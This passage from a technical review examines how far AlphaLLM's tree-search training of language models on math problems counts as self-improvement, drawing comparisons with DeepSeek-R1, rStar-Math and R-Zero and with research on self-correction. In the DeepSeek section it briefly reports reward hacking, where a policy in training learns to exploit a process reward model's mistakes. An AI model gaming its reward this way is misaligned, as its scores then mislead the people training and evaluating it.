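$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly changes from the reference count. If the policy and the reference are the same at the start, the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose that training makes the better continuation twice as probable and the worse one half as probable. With $\beta = 1$, the loss falls to about 0.22.

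The "curriculum" is the order of the pairs. Each pair gets a weight

$$w = r + \alpha p,$$

where $r$ measures how far apart the reward model scores the two members, and $p$ measures how much more probable the current policy finds the better one. Both run from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Training takes the highest-weighted pair from every question, then the second-highest from every question, and so on, so that it doesn't dwell on one problem. Clear-cut pairs therefore come first. The order changes between passes over the data, because $p$ changes as the policy learns. A pair with $r = 0.6$ and $p = 0.6$ has a weight of 0.9 and comes after one with a weight of 1.0. If its $p$ rises to 0.9, its weight becomes 1.05 and it moves ahead.

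Wang and colleagues tested smaller models than the original paper did. They didn't name the decoding method, but their scores appear to be for greedy decoding, without search.

| Accuracy (%) | Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.6 | 38.5 | 28.2 |
| AlphaLLM | 26.5 | 46.7 | 31.0 |
| With complete pairs | 29.7 | 52.3 | 31.6 |
| With stepwise pairs too, shuffled | 32.4 | 54.8 | 32.2 |
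| With both kinds, ordered (AlphaLLM-CPL) | 36.5 | 57.3 | 33.1 |

On GSM8K, the pairs added about 10 points to the accuracy from AlphaLLM's fine-tuning for both models, far more than the likely error. The policy could evidently still learn a good deal from the discarded branches. Ordering the pairs helped mostly in the second pass over the data, when accuracy kept rising with ordered pairs but fell slightly with randomly ordered ones. On MATH, the pairs added only 2.1 points, which could be chance if the subset had about 500 problems.

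The reported scores are probably a little high. Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) every 200 training steps and reported the best one from each run. They also chose $\alpha = 0.5$ after trying several values with Mistral-7B on GSM8K, and the 57.3% in the table is the best result from that experiment. Every method benefited from reporting its best checkpoint, but only AlphaLLM-CPL had an $\alpha$ to tune.

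The AlphaLLM-CPL paper reports no scores for these models with search, so readers cannot calculate what share of the search's advantage the method passed on to the policy. Nor can they compare that share with the half that AlphaLLM passed on with Llama-2-70B on GSM8K.

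## How much of this was self-improvement

AlphaLLM's training made the policy more accurate, at least on GSM8K. Tian and colleagues describe self-improvement as mainly using "the supervision from the knowledge inside the LLM", so whether the gain counts as self-improvement depends on how much the training loop drew on knowledge from elsewhere.

### What came from outside the model

The final-answer labels that the developers used to train the critics matter most in judging how much of this was self-improvement. There were about 7,500 for GSM8K and, depending on the version of the paper, 3,000 or 7,500 for MATH. Each label is only a short answer, but the developers could use it to grade 50 solutions to the same problem.

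On MATH, the policy had a lot of outside help before the loop began. WizardMath's developers had trained it on 96,000 examples with written solutions, using ChatGPT-generated data. *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing* lists AlphaLLM as using no rationales, but on MATH this is true only of the training that Tian and colleagues added.

Abel-002-7B, the small model that wrote the fast rollouts, also came from other researchers. They reported that it solved about 80% of GSM8K, while the policy it helped evaluate solved 57.8%. Accuracy hardly changed when Llama-2-70B wrote the rollouts instead, which suggests that the search didn't owe its success to a better solver. Using Python made more of a difference, adding 5.3 points on MATH.

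The model didn't write all of the synthetic questions either. For the second round on GSM8K, the developers took 7,900 questions from the MetaMath dataset, whose creators had used GPT-3.5-Turbo to reword human-written problems. The AlphaLLM paper doesn't specify what wrote the other questions, though its general description allows for hand-written rules, a strong language model or the policy itself.

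In the paper, "without additional annotations" therefore means only that nobody wrote solutions to the synthetic questions and that the loop didn't use their answers. The loop needed some human labelling to start, but could continue without more once the critics existed.

The developers argue that a few easily obtained labels improved the model a lot. Llama-2-70B did better after AlphaLLM's training than after training on human rationales. Requiring no outside input at all would also be too strict, since even AlphaGo Zero had the rules of Go. But those rules determine the result of every possible game, whereas the labels cover a few thousand problems and the critics have to extrapolate from them.

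The paper's main results don't include a simpler baseline that would have shown how much the loop added beyond the labels. The developers already had graded solutions from training the critics, and could have fine-tuned the policy on the correct ones without search, critics or synthetic questions. Eric Zelikman and colleagues had published a similar method, STaR, in 2022. The labels alone might have produced some of the policy's improvement.

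### Whether a model can judge its own answers

The developers trained critics because they doubted that a model could judge its own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, without telling them whether they had been right. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. The accuracy of Llama-2-70B-chat, a conversational version of AlphaLLM's starting model, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. Rewording the request for a review reduced some of the losses, but none of the wordings tested improved on the first answers.

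Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with this help but fell slightly without it, because the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, tested GPT-4 on problems whose solutions a program can check, including making 24 from four numbers, coloring the points of a graph, and planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Having GPT-4 critique its own answers lowered accuracy on almost all of these problems, largely because it rejected many valid solutions. Accuracy rose when a program did the checking.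 Most of that gain remained even when GPT-4 got no feedback and was asked the same question again until the program accepted an answer.

These results support one part of AlphaLLM's design, because the reliable verdict helped far more than the advice. AlphaLLM uses its critics only to score and select solutions, never to give the policy advice on revising them. The checker for the number puzzle was SymPy, which AlphaLLM's ORM can also use on MATH. But while SymPy can check whether an expression equals 24, the ORM still has to judge whether a solution has set up the right equation.

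Stechly and colleagues also questioned a common reason for expecting self-critique to work, that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. This is true of many problems when an algorithm does the checking. But they argued that if a language model answers by something closer to recall, the difficulty of the computation may have little to do with how well the model finds or checks solutions.

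Later evidence is more favorable to self-critique. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on a block-stacking benchmark from 49.8% to 89.3% without an outside checker. A perfect checker would have raised it to only 91.5%. Given the rules for each action, the model went through the plan step by step, checking whether each action was allowed and writing down the resulting state. It judged each plan five times and took a majority vote.

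The method depended heavily on its instructions. On a harder set of block problems, a version without voting raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%, but only to 57.5% when the researchers removed the rules and the instructions to verify each action. The gains also depended on the model's own ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o improved by more than 20 points on the block-stacking benchmark, while the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on block problems and improved only modestly on a set of package-delivery problems.

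The planning results are compatible with the earlier finding about math word problems. A block-stacking puzzle comes with a complete list of legal moves, so the model can check a plan by applying the rules mechanically. The problem about Sandy's phone bill has no such list, so checking an answer requires reading "in two years" as applying to both people. A model that misread the phrase when solving the problem may misread it again when checking.

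Models can also correct themselves while they are still writing. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted errors in partly written solutions and let models continue. Every model recovered from some of the errors, including models whose developers hadn't advertised this ability. All except DeepSeek's R1 still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. By 2025, then, language models could correct some of their reasoning errors, but not reliably.

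### The gap between judging and producing answers

A model can learn from its own answers only if it can select a batch that is better than its usual output. *Mind the Gap* (2024) calls the size of this advantage the generation-verification gap. In its simplest form, the gap is the accuracy of the answers the model keeps after judging them, minus the accuracy of all its answers.

Suppose that a policy is right with probability $p$, and that a critic accepts a share $r$ of the right solutions and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The accuracy of the accepted solutions is

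$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}.$$

This is higher than $p$ whenever $r$ is greater than $f$, so the critic only has to accept right solutions at a higher rate than wrong ones. It doesn't have to be good at solving problems, or even right most of the time.

The gap can be negative, and it depends on how the model is asked to judge its answers. In one of the GSM8K experiments in *Mind the Gap*, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-1.5, a Chinese open model, had a relative gap of −6.1% when it judged answers in a multiple-choice format, which means filtering made its answers worse. When it reasoned in writing before giving a score, the gap was +1.7%. The 7-billion-parameter version had a gap of +7.5% with multiple choice, so the larger model wasn't always better at judging its own answers.

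The formula also shows why AlphaLLM's fixed critics are a concern. If a policy is right half the time and a critic accepts 80% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, then 80% of the accepted solutions are right, a gap of 30 points over the policy's own accuracy. If training on them raises the policy's accuracy to 80% and the critic's acceptance rates for right and wrong solutions stay the same, 94% of the next accepted batch will be right, and the loop can continue with a smaller gap.

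But the wrong solutions in the training set are the ones the critic accepted by mistake, and the policy has learned to imitate them. If the critic now accepts 80% of wrong solutions as well as 80% of right ones, the accepted batch is no better than the policy's ordinary output, and the policy stops improving with a fifth of its answers still wrong. Updating the critic could help it distinguish right solutions from wrong ones again, but that would require new labels or another source of information about which solutions are right.

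AlphaLLM's critics show little sign of becoming outdated in the rounds it ran. On GSM8K, search removed 74% of the original policy's errors and 70% of the fine-tuned policy's. On MATH, the figures were 35% and 36%. One or two rounds may have been too few for the problem to appear.

It is harder to tell how much of AlphaLLM's gap came from the model itself. Majority voting gives a rough idea because it uses no labels or critics. With 50 solutions per problem, it achieved 59% of the ORM's gain over a single answer on GSM8K and 38% on MATH. The rest of the gain depended on what the ORM had learned from labels and, for MATH, also on Python.

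### Tree search or plain reinforcement learning

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published strong evidence for a simpler approach. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without a search tree or a learned critic for reasoning problems. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and a program checked the final answers. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

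Leaving aside a reward for correct formatting, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The training compares each solution's reward $r_i$ with the others for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, each right one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. AlphaLLM instead imitates one selected solution per question and learns nothing from the failures. R1-Zero's training also used far more solutions, about 5.3 million compared with at most 14,300 in AlphaLLM's two rounds on GSM8K.

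DeepSeek had also tried methods close to AlphaLLM's, and listed them under "Unsuccessful Attempts". It gave up on process reward models because general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps, it is hard to determine whether a step is correct, and a policy in training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The last problem, known as reward hacking, should be milder in AlphaLLM, which uses its critics to filter examples and doesn't train the policy directly to raise their scores. AlphaLLM can still teach the policy any mistakes that get through the filter.

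In DeepSeek's tree search, the model marked its reasoning steps with tags, and a value model guided the search through them. The company then trained both models on the results and repeated the process. To keep the tree manageable, it limited how far each node could extend, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The value model was also hard to train, and the search could not improve from one round to the next unless the value model did.

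DeepSeek's search differed from AlphaLLM's in ways that may matter. DeepSeek updated its value model as the policy changed, while AlphaLLM combined three critics and kept them fixed. AlphaLLM's solutions were also short, averaging fewer than ten nodes on MATH. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens on a set of 2024 competition problems, and solutions that long give a search far more chances to go wrong.

DeepSeek concluded that tree search can improve a model's answers when paired with a value model trained beforehand, but that repeatedly improving the model itself through search remains difficult. AlphaLLM's results fit this conclusion, since search produced most of the improvement and training transferred only part of it to the model. DeepSeek published no scores for its failed attempts and cautioned that they don't show that the methods can't work.

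Other researchers did get tree search to work in training. ReST-MCTS* (2024) uses known final answers to estimate the quality of each step, then retrains both the policy and the critic that scores the steps. Microsoft's rStar-Math (2025) also retrains both, over four rounds, and requires each step to include Python code that runs. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 58.8% to 90.0%, although the higher score, like AlphaLLM's, includes search when answering. Unlike AlphaLLM, both systems updated their critics. Both also relied on known answers to decide which solutions were right.

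*DeepSearch* (2025) combines the two approaches by building search trees during reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95% on six mathematics benchmarks. The small R1-derived model it descends from averaged 49.46%, but most of that difference came from long reinforcement learning that Nvidia had already done. DeepSearch added a little over one point in 50 training steps. Its efficiency is more impressive, since it used 5.7 times fewer GPU-hours than extended training without the search.

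AlphaLLM looks like an early example of a kind of system that later moved towards more reliable ways of checking answers. The 2026 survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* groups it with systems that combine several critics into one score, but takes its recommended settings for mathematics from three later systems, ReST-MCTS*, rStar-Math and LLaMA-Berry. The survey finds that search works best where something can reliably verify the answer. With a weak critic, more search can reduce accuracy, as Cobbe and colleagues had seen with their scorer.

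### Doing without labels

Unlike DeepSeek's training, AlphaLLM's loop does not need a known answer or a working test for every reasoning problem, and in this respect it was more ambitious. Two systems from 2025 went further by having the model create its own problems without a starting set of human questions and labels.

In Absolute Zero, a single model proposes small programming puzzles and then solves them. For example, it might have to predict a program's output for a given input. A Python interpreter runs the program to get the correct answer, so no human labels are needed. Because the method relies on this exact outside checker, it is limited to problems that a computer can settle by running code.

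R-Zero, from a Tencent team that included AlphaLLM's Haitao Mi and Dong Yu, has no such checker. It starts with two copies of one model, a "Challenger" that writes questions and a "Solver" that answers them. The Challenger earns its highest reward for questions on which the Solver gives its most common answer about half the time, so the questions should get harder as the Solver improves, which AlphaLLM's reworded problems could not do. The Solver then trains on its most common answers as if they were correct.

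The majority answer can be wrong, especially on hard questions. In R-Zero, the accuracy of the majority answers used to train the Solver fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, though the Solver still improved. Making the questions harder solved one of AlphaLLM's problems but worsened another, because the model's ability to judge answers did not improve as fast as the questions got harder.

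"Recursive self-improvement" usually refers to feedback in which AI speeds up the research that produces its successors, and none of these loops involves AI doing AI research. AlphaLLM's policy wrote solutions to math problems, while people designed the search, trained the critics and decided when to stop. A better policy gave the next round better solutions to learn from, but it didn't help anyone invent a better training method.

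Work unrelated to AlphaLLM now provides evidence of such a speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.
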